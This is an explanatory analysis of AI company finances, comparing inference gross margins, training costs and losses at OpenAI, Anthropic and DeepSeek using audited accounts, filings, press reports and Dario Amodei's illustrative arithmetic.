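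Sevilla and colleagues compared this gross profit with the cost of developing GPT-5 to find out whether the model paid for itself. They estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on research compute and $4.6 billion on staff. They assume that work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3, on 16 April, and they assign 35% of the year's spending, about $5 billion, to the period between the two releases. The $5 billion is a fair estimate, although the 35% looks too high. If spending grew 2.3-fold over the year, as they assume, about 29% of it fell in that period, or $4.3 billion. But OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development that year, according to its audited accounts, and 29% of that is $5.5 billion.

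GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to earn $5 billion of gross profit at its existing rate, but OpenAI replaced it after four. Competition was one reason, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's underlying model within three months. Free competitors further shorten the time during which a developer can charge premium prices for an expensive model, according to *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (2026).

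The best reply is that OpenAI kept its customers after it replaced GPT-5. Revenue rose from $1.7 billion in December to about $2.1 billion in February under GPT-5.2, which presumably benefited from some of GPT-5's research. Counting both models, Sevilla and colleagues put gross profit at about $4 billion and development costs at more than $7 billion. The loss is proportionally smaller than for GPT-5 alone, and they think another three months might close the gap. Frequent releases also give a company more chances to raise prices. In May 2026, The Information ran an article headlined *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost*.

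A model's short life limits how much gross profit the company can collect before it has to pay for the next model. It does not change the inference gross margin. A model with a 30% margin has that margin whether the company sells it for four months or four years.

### Training as a cost of staying in business

Zitron's other main argument would hold even if serving were cheap. In *Why Are We Still Doing This?*, Zitron argues that an AI company needs training as much as it needs inference. Manufacturers subtract raw materials and direct labour when they calculate gross margin, so Zitron thinks AI companies should subtract training, and calls leaving it out "an act of deception". By this standard, the high margins Anthropic has reported in 2026 prove little. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, notes that the company's 80% margin excludes training costs.

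Zitron is right that an AI company can't stop training for long and keep its customers. But as Obsolete emphasizes, a new customer adds to the serving bill, not to the cost of a model the company has already trained. If customers pay more than they cost to serve, the company can therefore grow until it covers its training costs, provided those costs grow more slowly than its gross profit. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold and its spending on research compute 2.3-fold. Gross profit started from a much lower level than that spending, however, so the dollar gap between them still widened.

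Zitron also disputes Anthropic's operating profit for the second quarter of 2026. When the press reported in May that the company expected to make $559 million, Zitron attributed the profit to a temporary discount. Anthropic had agreed to rent computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced fee in May and June. The actual operating profit was $974 million, according to *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss* (Rijo, 2026). Two months at full price would have cost $2.5 billion, so a discount of 39% or more could account for the whole profit. Zitron has no figure for the discount, and the lower fee may have bought less computing while SpaceX brought the chips into service. Even if Zitron is right about the overall profit, that doesn't imply that Anthropic loses money on its customers.

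Zitron's latest articles are mostly about outside financing. *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) notes that OpenAI spent $12.1 billion on cost of revenue and on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $5.7 billion. In October it tried to raise $30 billion and got $11 billion. Anthropic is vulnerable in a different way because it has committed to more than $430 billion of payments that it can't cancel, according to *Exit Liquidity* (Zitron, 2026), while much of its revenue comes from customers without long-term contracts, according to its filing (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). If those customers used Claude less, Anthropic's revenue would fall, but it would still owe most of those payments.

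Both companies, however, have enough money to pay for a good deal of training before revenue from customers has to cover it. OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, enough to cover a quarterly gap of $6.4 billion for almost three years, and it has since received tens of billions more from Amazon and SoftBank. Anthropic has $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive.

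## The view that serving is profitable enough to pay for training

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI don't dispute that their companies have spent far more than they earned, but they explain it differently from Zitron. They say customers pay well above what it costs to serve them, and the losses come from a decision to train a much larger model each time. Anthropic's gross margin is above 80% before subtracting partners' share of revenue and the cost of training, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026). If the executives are right, a developer could end its losses by training less, which wouldn't work if it lost money on each customer.

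### Each model as a separate business

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the argument in an August 2025 podcast interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In Amodei's example, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also trains a model for $1 billion, which earns $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it trains another for $10 billion. The first two models each earn twice their training cost, but the company's annual loss grows from $100 million in 2023 to $8 billion in 2025.

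The last column of the table continues the example for another year, assuming that the third model also earns twice its cost and that the fourth costs no more than the third.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the previous year's model | 0 | $0.2bn | $2bn | $20bn |
| Cost of training the next model | $0.1bn | $1bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| Company's profit or loss | −$0.1bn | −$0.8bn | −$8bn | +$10bn |

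The company becomes profitable once its training costs stop growing. Amodei compares it to a drug company that develops one drug, then ten if the first works, then a hundred.

These figures leave out the cost of serving, and Amodei called the example "cartoonish" for that reason. He included serving in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In that example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and it brings in $4 billion in revenue, for a profit of $2 billion. The company still loses $7 billion in the year of those sales because it is spending $10 billion on the next model.

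The same two formulas fit both examples:

profit on a model = (k × m − 1) × X

company's profit in the year it sells that model = (k × m − g) × X

In the example Amodei gave Patel, a model that costs X to train earns 4 times that in revenue (k = 4) at an inference gross margin of 75% (m = 0.75), and the next model costs 10 times as much to train (g = 10). Each dollar spent on training brings back $3 of gross profit, while the company spends $10 on the next model. The company would break even if the next model cost 3 times as much (g = 3). Amodei thinks the industry's computing power is growing about threefold a year, and if training costs grew at that rate, the loss in the example would disappear. He expects this growth to slow eventually, because even if AI raised economic growth to 10–20% a year, the economy couldn't support tripling computing power every year for long.

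Salaries, other costs or a lower margin would make both results worse. A model that brings in revenue of twice its training cost pays for itself only if the margin is above 50%. At the 33% margin that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025, revenue would have to be three times the training cost. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 had brought in only about 40 cents of gross profit per dollar of development cost by the time OpenAI replaced it.

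The account also depends on every generation of models selling well, and the newest one always has most of the money riding on it. By the end of 2025, the company in Amodei's first example has spent $11.1 billion on three models and earned $2.2 billion. If the third model earns $5 billion instead of $20 billion, the three together lose $3.9 billion, even though the first two each earned twice what they cost. Amodei accepts that this could happen if models stopped improving. He told Collison that the industry would then take a one-time loss and return to its earlier size.

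He expects larger models to sell because he thinks customers pay roughly in proportion to the cost of training. He says a drug company often values a model like a smart PhD student about ten times as much as one like a smart undergraduate. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* identifies this proportionality as one of the assumptions the whole account depends on.

Anthropic's revenue has kept pace so far. It rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*), or slightly more than tenfold a year. But better models may not have caused all of that growth. Amodei also told Collison that businesses use existing models for far less than they can do, and that large companies would offer huge potential even if the models stopped improving. Some of the revenue he credits to each new model may therefore have come from customers who were slow to adopt AI and would have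 paid for the old model.

Amodei made up his figures to illustrate the argument, and he declined to make any specific claim when Collison suggested that models earn back their cost in nine to twelve months. Anthropic also has an interest in this way of counting, which presents its losses as investment in the next profitable model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026) reports that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, said training costs were driving AI companies to go public. Anthropic has since gone public, and Phillips writes in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (2026) that its new shareholders will watch whether it can stop depending on constant new capital from investors and suppliers.

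### Half the computing for customers

Patel objected that a company that stopped training would keep its profits for only about two months, so nobody can treat a model as a standalone business. Amodei agreed that training the next model is part of the business, but he had another argument, in which training is a permanent cost.

A developer has to order compute a year or two before it knows how many customers it will have. Suppose it pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half of it for research. The other half serves customers who pay $150 billion, so the gross margin is 67%. In the budget identity from the first section, gross profit is $100 billion. Half of that pays for research compute and $50 billion is left, so the company needs no outside finance.

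Once the company has signed the contracts, demand determines how it divides the computing between serving and research. The table shows what happens if every dollar spent on serving still brings in $3 of revenue and research gets whatever computing customers don't use.

| Demand | Computing for customers | Computing for research | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the forecast | $25bn | $75bn | $75bn | −$25bn |
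| Two thirds of the forecast | $33bn | $67bn | $100bn | 0 |
| As forecast | $50bn | $50bn | $150bn | +$50bn |
| 40% above the forecast | $70bn | $30bn | $210bn | +$110bn |

Amodei told Patel that the company would be unprofitable if demand fell short of the forecast. With his numbers, demand would have to fall short by more than a third. The company makes a profit whenever the share of computing used for research is smaller than the gross margin, which is 67% here. A real company has other costs, so a smaller shortfall would eliminate its profit. If salaries, sales and offices cost $30 billion, a 13% shortfall would be enough.

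In this example, research uses the most computing in the year when sales are weakest. When demand is half the forecast, gross profit is $50 billion and research uses $75 billion of computing, so outside finance must supply the other $25 billion. The company would presumably order less computing for later years. A forecaster who calculated each year's training from that year's revenue would at first predict a fall in training compute when it would actually rise. Unexpectedly high demand raises profit but takes computing away from research, as happened when OpenAI borrowed capacity from its researchers in March 2025.

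Patel also asked why a company that expects fast AI progress would put only half its computing into research. Amodei answered that returns to training are logarithmic, so each further improvement takes a multiple of the computing used so far. Raising research's share from 50% to 70% multiplies its computing by only 1.4, and the extra $20 billion might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. No company would use all its computing for research, because without revenue it couldn't raise money or order next year's computing.

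He offered the even split as a rough figure, and OpenAI came close to it in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that research took 49% of OpenAI's computing, well above the 33% margin, and that computing alone cost the company $4 billion more than its revenue. The margin he assumed, above 50%, was therefore not realistic for OpenAI that year.

Fast growth makes a wrong forecast more dangerous. Amodei said that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year, which would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If the company ordered $1 trillion a year of computing on that basis and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, it would inevitably go bankrupt. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion. Anthropic therefore ordered less computing than the trend implied and accepted the risk that it couldn't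 serve all the demand.

He added that Anthropic could be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter, and its revenue reached $17 billion in the third, twelve times the figure a year earlier, Rubio-Licht reports. Lorica calculates that Anthropic earned $2.08 in the second quarter for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, including training, up from about 40 cents in early 2025. The figure in Amodei's example is $1.50. By his argument, the figure should be higher when demand exceeds the forecast, although the SpaceX discount that Zitron describes would also have raised Anthropic's.

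The same arithmetic would work against Anthropic if growth slowed, because it now expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. OpenAI worried about this in early 2025. It branched out into consumer apps and media partly to have a use for its chips if revenue grew slowly, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Sam Altman now says this reasoning sounds absurd, because the industry's revenue grew faster than anyone expected.

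### What DeepSeek disclosed

Amodei's margins were hypothetical, but in March 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published actual usage figures for 24 hours of its service. Its models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to The Decoder. For 56.3% of the input tokens, the system could reuse stored results from earlier requests (a "cache"), which saves computing. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the prices for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. Multiplying the token counts by these prices gives the day's theoretical revenue.

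| | Tokens | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, from the cache | 342bn | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Read, not from the cache | 266bn | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Written | 168bn | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776bn | | $562,000 |

DeepSeek's theoretical revenue for the day was $562,027. According to Lee's *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*, it served that day's requests with an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the chips cost $87,072 for the day, which leaves a theoretical profit of $474,955.

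DeepSeek advertised this as a return of 545%, which is the profit divided by the cost. The same profit is 85% of revenue, which is the gross margin. The margin doesn't depend much on the assumed rent. Lee thinks a similar chip, the H100, rented for between $1.75 and $2.50 an hour on long contracts, which would give margins between 86% and 81%.

Revenue is the weak part of the calculation. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports that DeepSeek acknowledged its actual revenue was "substantially lower". DeepSeek calculated the theoretical figure by pricing every token at R1 rates, but its other model, V3, was much cheaper. People who used the website or the app paid nothing, and paying customers got a discount at night. The costs included serving all of these users. If DeepSeek earned half the theoretical revenue, its margin was 69%, and if it earned a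 quarter, 38%. If it earned less than about 15%, it lost money on serving.

DeepSeek also saved money by moving chips to research at night, when fewer people used its models. Serving took 2,224 chips at the busiest time. If DeepSeek had rented that many all day and left the spare ones idle, its theoretical margin would have been 81%.

The disclosure is good evidence that a well-run service can produce tokens for much less than their list price, even at prices below OpenAI's. It doesn't show the margins of American companies, whose models may cost more to run. A high margin also pays for little training when revenue is small. DeepSeek's theoretical revenue is about $205 million a year, and its theoretical gross profit is about $173 million. That profit wouldn't cover the final training run of 10^26 operations in the first section's example, which costs $220 million before any spending on experiments.

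### OpenAI without training

At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was "profitable on inference" and would be "a very profitable company" if it didn't pay for training, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). Forum user 827a quotes a weaker version from *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast whose hosts had also been to a dinner with Altman. The hosts recalled that Altman looked to Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, for confirmation, and that Lightcap answered, "we're pretty close."

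OpenAI's margin for 2025 was positive even with free users included, so Altman was right about inference, but he was wrong about the company as a whole. Lightcap's answer was closer to the truth. Going by the audited accounts that Zitron reported, OpenAI would have spent $14.8 billion that year even without any research and development, against revenue of $13.1 billion, for a loss of $1.7 billion. The loss would have been larger if it had cut only training runs and experiments and kept its researchers.

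Altman made a more careful claim in December 2025, in an interview quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI’s Bet On Profitability*. He said that OpenAI would be profitable "way, way earlier" if its training costs weren't growing so much, and that serving would eventually outgrow them. He suggested that people should start to worry if OpenAI had a lot of computing it couldn't sell at a profit. That would be hard to see from outside, because a company can give unsold computing to its researchers, as in Amodei's example. Comparing research's share of computing with the gross margin would be a better test.

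By 2026, Altman was arguing that the size of the margin hardly matters. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes him as saying that OpenAI buys or rents computing and resells it "at a margin", and that any positive margin is enough because demand is unlimited. In July an interviewer asked how OpenAI could recover its training costs if competitors used its models' output to train cheaper ones. Altman replied that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training, 龙 reports. A 10% margin would yield $300 billion on $3 trillion of revenue, but only $5 billion on the $50 billion of annualized revenue that the press reported for OpenAI in October 2026. That $5 billion is about a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

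## What OpenAI's accounts show

Press reports have put OpenAI's 2025 gross margin at 33%, 43% and about 70%. All three may be correct, because they subtract different costs. On revenue of $13.07 billion, a 33% margin leaves $4.3 billion and a 70% margin leaves $9.1 billion, so a forecaster who picks the wrong figure can be off by a factor of two.

### The audited figures

OpenAI is private and doesn't publish its accounts. The best figures come from audited statements for 2024 and 2025 that Zitron obtained and described in June 2026. The Financial Times verified them, and its own report, which Stan (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, gives the same rounded totals for 2025.

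| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70bn | $13.07bn | 3.5× |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65bn | $7.50bn | 2.8× |
| Gross profit | $1.05bn | $5.57bn | 5.3× |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% | |
| Research and development | $7.81bn | $19.18bn | 2.5× |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11bn | $5.73bn | 5.2× |
| General and administrative | $0.91bn | $1.57bn | 1.7× |
| Operating loss | $8.78bn | $20.92bn | 2.4× |

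The gross margin, calculated from the first two rows, rose by 14 percentage points in a year because cost of revenue grew more slowly than revenue.

Many headlines used the net loss of $38.5 billion instead, but that figure is a poor measure of the cost of AI. It includes a $41.55 billion non-cash charge for changes in the value of investors' claims on the company, which OpenAI recorded in the year it became a for-profit business. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts the loss without this charge at about $8 billion, which looks too low. The total loss was $60.35 billion before OpenAI assigned part of it to other owners. Subtracting the charge from that total leaves $18.8 billion, close to the operating loss.

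### Paying users and free users

The audited margin rose, but The Information reported a margin that fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* calls this figure an "adjusted" gross margin, so it may be defined differently from the audited one. A 33% margin implies costs of $8.8 billion in 2025, compared with an audited cost of revenue of $7.5 billion.

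The cost of running the models accounts for most of that $8.8 billion. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile of the company, puts inference at $8.4 billion for the year. If that is right, at least $0.9 billion of it must be outside the audited cost of revenue, which was $7.5 billion.

The missing cost is probably the cost of serving free users. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, but only about 50 million pay, according to TechSpot. Sevilla and colleagues count the cost of serving free users as sales and marketing. Subtracting the $4.5 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on serving paying users from the $8.4 billion leaves $3.9 billion for everyone else.

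The size of OpenAI's sales and marketing expense supports the view that it includes $3.9 billion for free users. If it does, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion, or 14% of revenue, on ordinary sales and marketing. If it doesn't, OpenAI spent 44% of revenue on ordinary sales and marketing, a much larger share than at established software companies.

The 70% figure is OpenAI's compute margin for October 2025, which excludes free users. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) gives a margin of 52% for the end of 2024. It also says the October figure was double that of January 2024, so the January margin was about 35%. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company hadn't released the numbers and declined to comment further.

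Serving costs of $4.5 billion for paying users imply a compute margin of 66% for all of 2025. That fits a margin that started the year near 52% and reached 70% by October. PitchBook has a lower estimate of $2.9 billion for serving free users, which would leave $5.5 billion for paying users and a compute margin of 58%. This fits less well, because OpenAI earned much of its revenue late in the year, when the margin was highest.

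### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft rents computing power to OpenAI and takes a share of its revenue. OpenAI's accounts list $17.2 billion of expenses to Microsoft in 2025, half of all its costs. Of this, $10.59 billion was research and development, $6.05 billion cost of revenue, $0.53 billion sales and marketing, and $0.04 billion administration. The published figures don't show how much of the $6.05 billion was rent for chips and how much was Microsoft's share of revenue.

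The revenue share normally belongs in cost of revenue. At the reported rate of 20%, it would have been $2.6 billion in 2025. But the payments in the leaked documents about OpenAI's use of Azure were below that rate. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* lists $109.5 million for the second quarter of 2024 and $139.2 million for the third. Press reports at the time put OpenAI's monthly revenue at about $283 million in June and $300 million in August, so Microsoft received about 13% of revenue in the second quarter and 15% in the third. For the first nine months of 2025, the same comparison gives about 10%.

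One possible reason is that Microsoft also pays OpenAI a share of some of its own sales, and the documents may show only the difference between the two payments. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was therefore probably between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion.

The 33% margin can't include these payments, because adding even $1.3 billion to the $8.4 billion of inference costs would raise the total to $9.7 billion and lower the margin to 26%. The table combines these amounts, using the press figures for paying and free users. The audited column's total comes from the accounts, but its breakdown is inferred.

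| Cost in 2025 | Adjusted gross margin | Audited gross margin | Compute margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying users | $4.5bn | $4.5bn | $4.5bn |
| Serving free users | $3.9bn | In sales and marketing | Left out |
| Microsoft's revenue share | Left out | $1.3–2.6bn | Left out |
| Other costs | $0.4bn | $0.4–1.7bn | Left out |
| Total | $8.8bn | $7.5bn | $4.5bn |
| Margin | 33% | 43% | 66% (70% in October) |

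The "other costs" are whatever it takes to reach the total. They could include customer support, payment fees and networking equipment.

The 2024 figures provide a rough check. If the compute margin rose from 35% to 52% during the year and averaged about 45%, serving paying users cost about $2.0 billion. Microsoft's revenue share, at 10% to 20%, adds $0.4 billion to $0.7 billion, for a total of $2.4 billion to $2.7 billion. The audited cost of revenue was $2.65 billion. The cost of serving paying users plus Microsoft's share is therefore close to the audited cost of revenue in both years, and the rise in gross margin from 28% to 43% probably reflects a real fall in the cost of serving each dollar of paid use.

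The partner sales that OpenAI books net may also raise the margin by adding revenue with almost no serving costs. The effect was probably small in 2025, when Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million. Even if all of that was profit, removing it would lower the audited margin by only about one percentage point.

SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, was a larger customer. It paid $867 million, or 7% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI rightly counts this as revenue, but it could disappear if SoftBank were no longer willing to invest.

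Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue will matter less. Sacra reports that a May 2026 deal caps the total at $38 billion through 2030, compared with about $135 billion under the previous terms. At a 20% rate, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue and would then keep all further revenue.

### What the public figures can't settle

Only $0.53 billion of OpenAI's sales and marketing costs went to Microsoft, which is a problem for this reconciliation. If those costs include $3.9 billion of computing for free users, OpenAI must have bought at least $3.4 billion of it from other suppliers. That is possible, since OpenAI rents from several cloud companies, but it would mean that Microsoft, its largest supplier, served very few of ChatGPT's free users.

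The leaked Azure documents make this harder to believe. They list $8.7 billion of inference spending in the first nine months of 2025, but OpenAI paid Microsoft only $6.6 billion outside research and development for the whole year. Subtracting the revenue share leaves between $4.0 billion and $5.3 billion for serving customers on Azure. At least $3.4 billion of the inference spending must therefore have been counted as research and development, unless the terms mean different things in the two sets of documents.

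Much of that could be genuine research, since a cloud company might label any use of a model as inference. But OpenAI may also have counted some of the cost of serving free users as research, and outsiders can't tell how much. If it did, the sales and marketing line includes less of that cost than Sevilla and colleagues suppose.

The fall in the adjusted margin is also hard to interpret. The Decoder attributes it to inference costs, which quadrupled in 2025 because demand exceeded expectations and OpenAI had to buy expensive capacity at short notice, while revenue grew only 3.5-fold. That would lower the margin, but the 2024 cost figure may have left something out. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting that year. Subtracting about $2.0 billion for paying users leaves only $0.4 billion for free users, compared with $3.9 billion a year later. Spending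 on free users would then have grown almost tenfold, while ChatGPT's audience grew much less.

The 2024 figure probably covered only part of the cost of free users. The Azure documents, which show $3.8 billion of inference in 2024, also suggest this. If so, the true adjusted margin for 2024 was below 40%, and the drop to 33% was smaller than it looks or didn't happen. Settling this would require a breakdown of serving costs by type of user for both years, which OpenAI has not published.

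Subtracting every cost except research and development from revenue avoids most of these problems. The result is the same whether OpenAI counts the cost of serving free users in cost of revenue or in sales and marketing. It was a shortfall of $1.0 billion in 2024, or 26% of revenue, and $1.7 billion in 2025, or 13% of revenue. The shortfall shrank relative to revenue, but OpenAI's business apart from research still contributed nothing to the research budget.

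These figures include shares given to employees, which cost OpenAI no cash. Sevilla and colleagues estimate this stock pay at $6 billion in 2025 and assign 40% of it to work other than research. Without that $2.4 billion, the shortfall would become a surplus of $0.7 billion, or 5% of revenue.

### The research budget

OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, about one and a half times its revenue. Of that, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which Zitron thinks was most likely for training. If all of the Microsoft money paid for computing, OpenAI spent more on research compute from Microsoft alone than the $8.3 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimated for all suppliers.

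The other $8.6 billion includes salaries and data. Subtracting Sevilla and colleagues' estimates of $4.6 billion for research staff, $1 billion for data and $0.4 billion for offices leaves $2.6 billion, which may have paid for computing from other suppliers. So OpenAI's research compute would have cost between $10.6 billion and $13.2 billion, or 81% to 101% of revenue. If the Microsoft payments include some of the cost of serving free users, the true figure is lower.

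OpenAI's gross profit of $5.57 billion was less than the $7.3 billion it spent on sales, marketing and administration, so outside finance paid for nearly all of the research. Without those expenses, gross profit would have covered about half of the Microsoft payments for research.

### Three quarters of 2026

OpenAI's 2026 results have also reached the press through documents for shareholders and investors. The table draws mainly on 龙 (2026), *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, for the first quarter; CBINEWS (2026), *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧*, for the second; and Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, for the third. The adjusted loss excludes stock pay. The second quarter's stock pay is the difference between the two reported losses, and the third quarter's operating loss is the sum of the adjusted loss and stock pay.

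| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7bn | $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Operating loss | $9.3bn | $12.3bn | $13.5bn |
| Stock pay | $2.3bn | $2.2bn | $2.6bn |
| Adjusted operating loss | $7.0bn | $10.1bn | $10.9bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | −122% | −150% | −109% |
| All costs except stock pay | $12.7bn | $16.8bn | $20.9bn |
| Gross margin | 39% | Not reported | Not reported |

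OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that sales to businesses doubled during the quarter and now make up more than half of revenue. Dina adds that aggressive price cuts helped.

The adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109% because revenue grew faster, not because OpenAI restrained its spending. Costs other than stock pay rose by about $4 billion in each of the second and third quarters, while revenue rose by $1.0 billion in the second and $3.3 billion in the third.

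OpenAI's most recent gross margin is 39%, for the first quarter of 2026, when cost of revenue was $3.5 billion. The margin was 33% a year earlier, and 龙 concludes that serving is becoming cheaper as the company grows. Whether the 39% supports that conclusion depends on how the margin is defined. If it follows the adjusted definition, it is six points above the 33% for all of 2025. If it follows the audited definition, it should be compared with the 43% for all of 2025. With revenue of about $1.9 billion and a margin of 33% in the first quarter of 2025, OpenAI would have needed a margin of about 44% over the rest of that year to reach 43%. The 39% would then be five points below the margin for the rest of 2025.

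Excluding research and development, the first quarter looks much like the year before. The operating loss was $9.3 billion, and research and development cost $8.6 billion, so the rest of the business lost $0.7 billion, or 12% of revenue.

Nobody has reported a gross margin for the second or third quarter. A larger share of business customers should have raised it, since companies pay for what they use, and price cuts should have lowered it. If it was still 39% in the third quarter, gross profit was $3.9 billion. OpenAI's other costs that quarter, excluding stock pay, were $14.8 billion. OpenAI expects margins between 52% and 67% in the coming years, according to The Decoder. Even a 67% margin would have produced a third-quarter gross profit of $6.7 billion, less than half of those other costs.

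Serving costs for 2026 may also exceed the $14.1 billion projection given by Sacra. If every quarter matched the first, cost of revenue would reach $14 billion for the year, and revenue has grown by 75% since that quarter. Serving costs would stay near the projection only if OpenAI served far more paid use at almost the same cost, or if a large part of its cost of revenue came from items other than inference.

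OpenAI's forecast of its cash needs has changed too. In June it reportedly expected to use $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. By December it expected to use $45 billion and $40 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The two-year total rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion, so OpenAI mostly expects to spend the money earlier. It used $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the other three quarters would have to average almost $14 billion each to match the forecast.

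### Choosing a margin

The costs a forecaster has to subtract depend on the margin they start from. If they use the audited 43%, they subtract the whole sales and marketing line. If they use 33%, they have to take the cost of free users out of that line and subtract Microsoft's share separately. If that share was $2.6 billion and free users cost $3.9 billion, both methods give a shortfall of $1.7 billion before research. Leaving free users in the sales and marketing line when using the 33% margin would count them twice and make the shortfall $3.9 billion too large.

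| Measure | Value | Costs it includes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute margin | 52% at the end of 2024, 70% in October 2025 | Serving paying users | Do paying customers cover the computing they use? |
| Adjusted gross margin | 40% in 2024, 33% in 2025 | Serving paying and free users, probably with some free users missing in 2024 | How much revenue is left after serving everyone? |
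| Audited gross margin | 28% in 2024, 43% in 2025 | Cost of revenue, probably including Microsoft's share but not free users | How much do sales contribute before marketing, free users and research? |
| Margin before research | −26% in 2024, −13% in 2025, −12% in early 2026 | Everything except research and development | Does revenue pay for any research? |
| Adjusted operating margin | −122%, −150% and −109% in the first three quarters of 2026 | Everything except stock pay | How far does revenue fall short of all other costs, including research? |

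## What Anthropic's share-sale filing shows

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the American public, so its finances are easier to examine than OpenAI's. It published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, with results through June. An amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, gives an expected price of $70 to $78 a share.

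The figures in these documents are consistent with an inference gross margin of about 85% in 2026, far above any margin reported for OpenAI. But that margin depends on an estimate of how much of Anthropic's computing served customers, and it leaves out the share of sales that cloud companies keep for selling Anthropic's models.

### Revenue and compute

Anthropic reports a "compute and infrastructure" expense that covers both serving and research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter. It also puts second-quarter revenue at 2.08 times the compute expense, which is enough to split the first-half expense into quarters. In the table, "other costs" are all the remaining expenses deducted to reach the operating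 result, including salaries, sales expenses and partners' shares of revenue.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Other costs | $3.0bn | $5.0bn | $7.7bn |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |

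Anthropic's revenue was higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it was $4.6 billion. Revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter and 144% in the second (Hobart, 2026, *Understanding Anthropic*). Growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter, when costs rose faster than revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Anthropic's net loss is as misleading as OpenAI's. Of the $104.0 billion net loss over the nine months, $94.3 billion was a similar non-cash charge for the rising value of investors' claims on the company. The operating loss for the same period was $1.3 billion. Operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

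### How much of the compute served customers

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the first-half compute bill went to serving customers, and describes this share as an estimate. The share can hardly be measured exactly, because serving and research use many of the same chips and somebody has to decide how to divide their cost.

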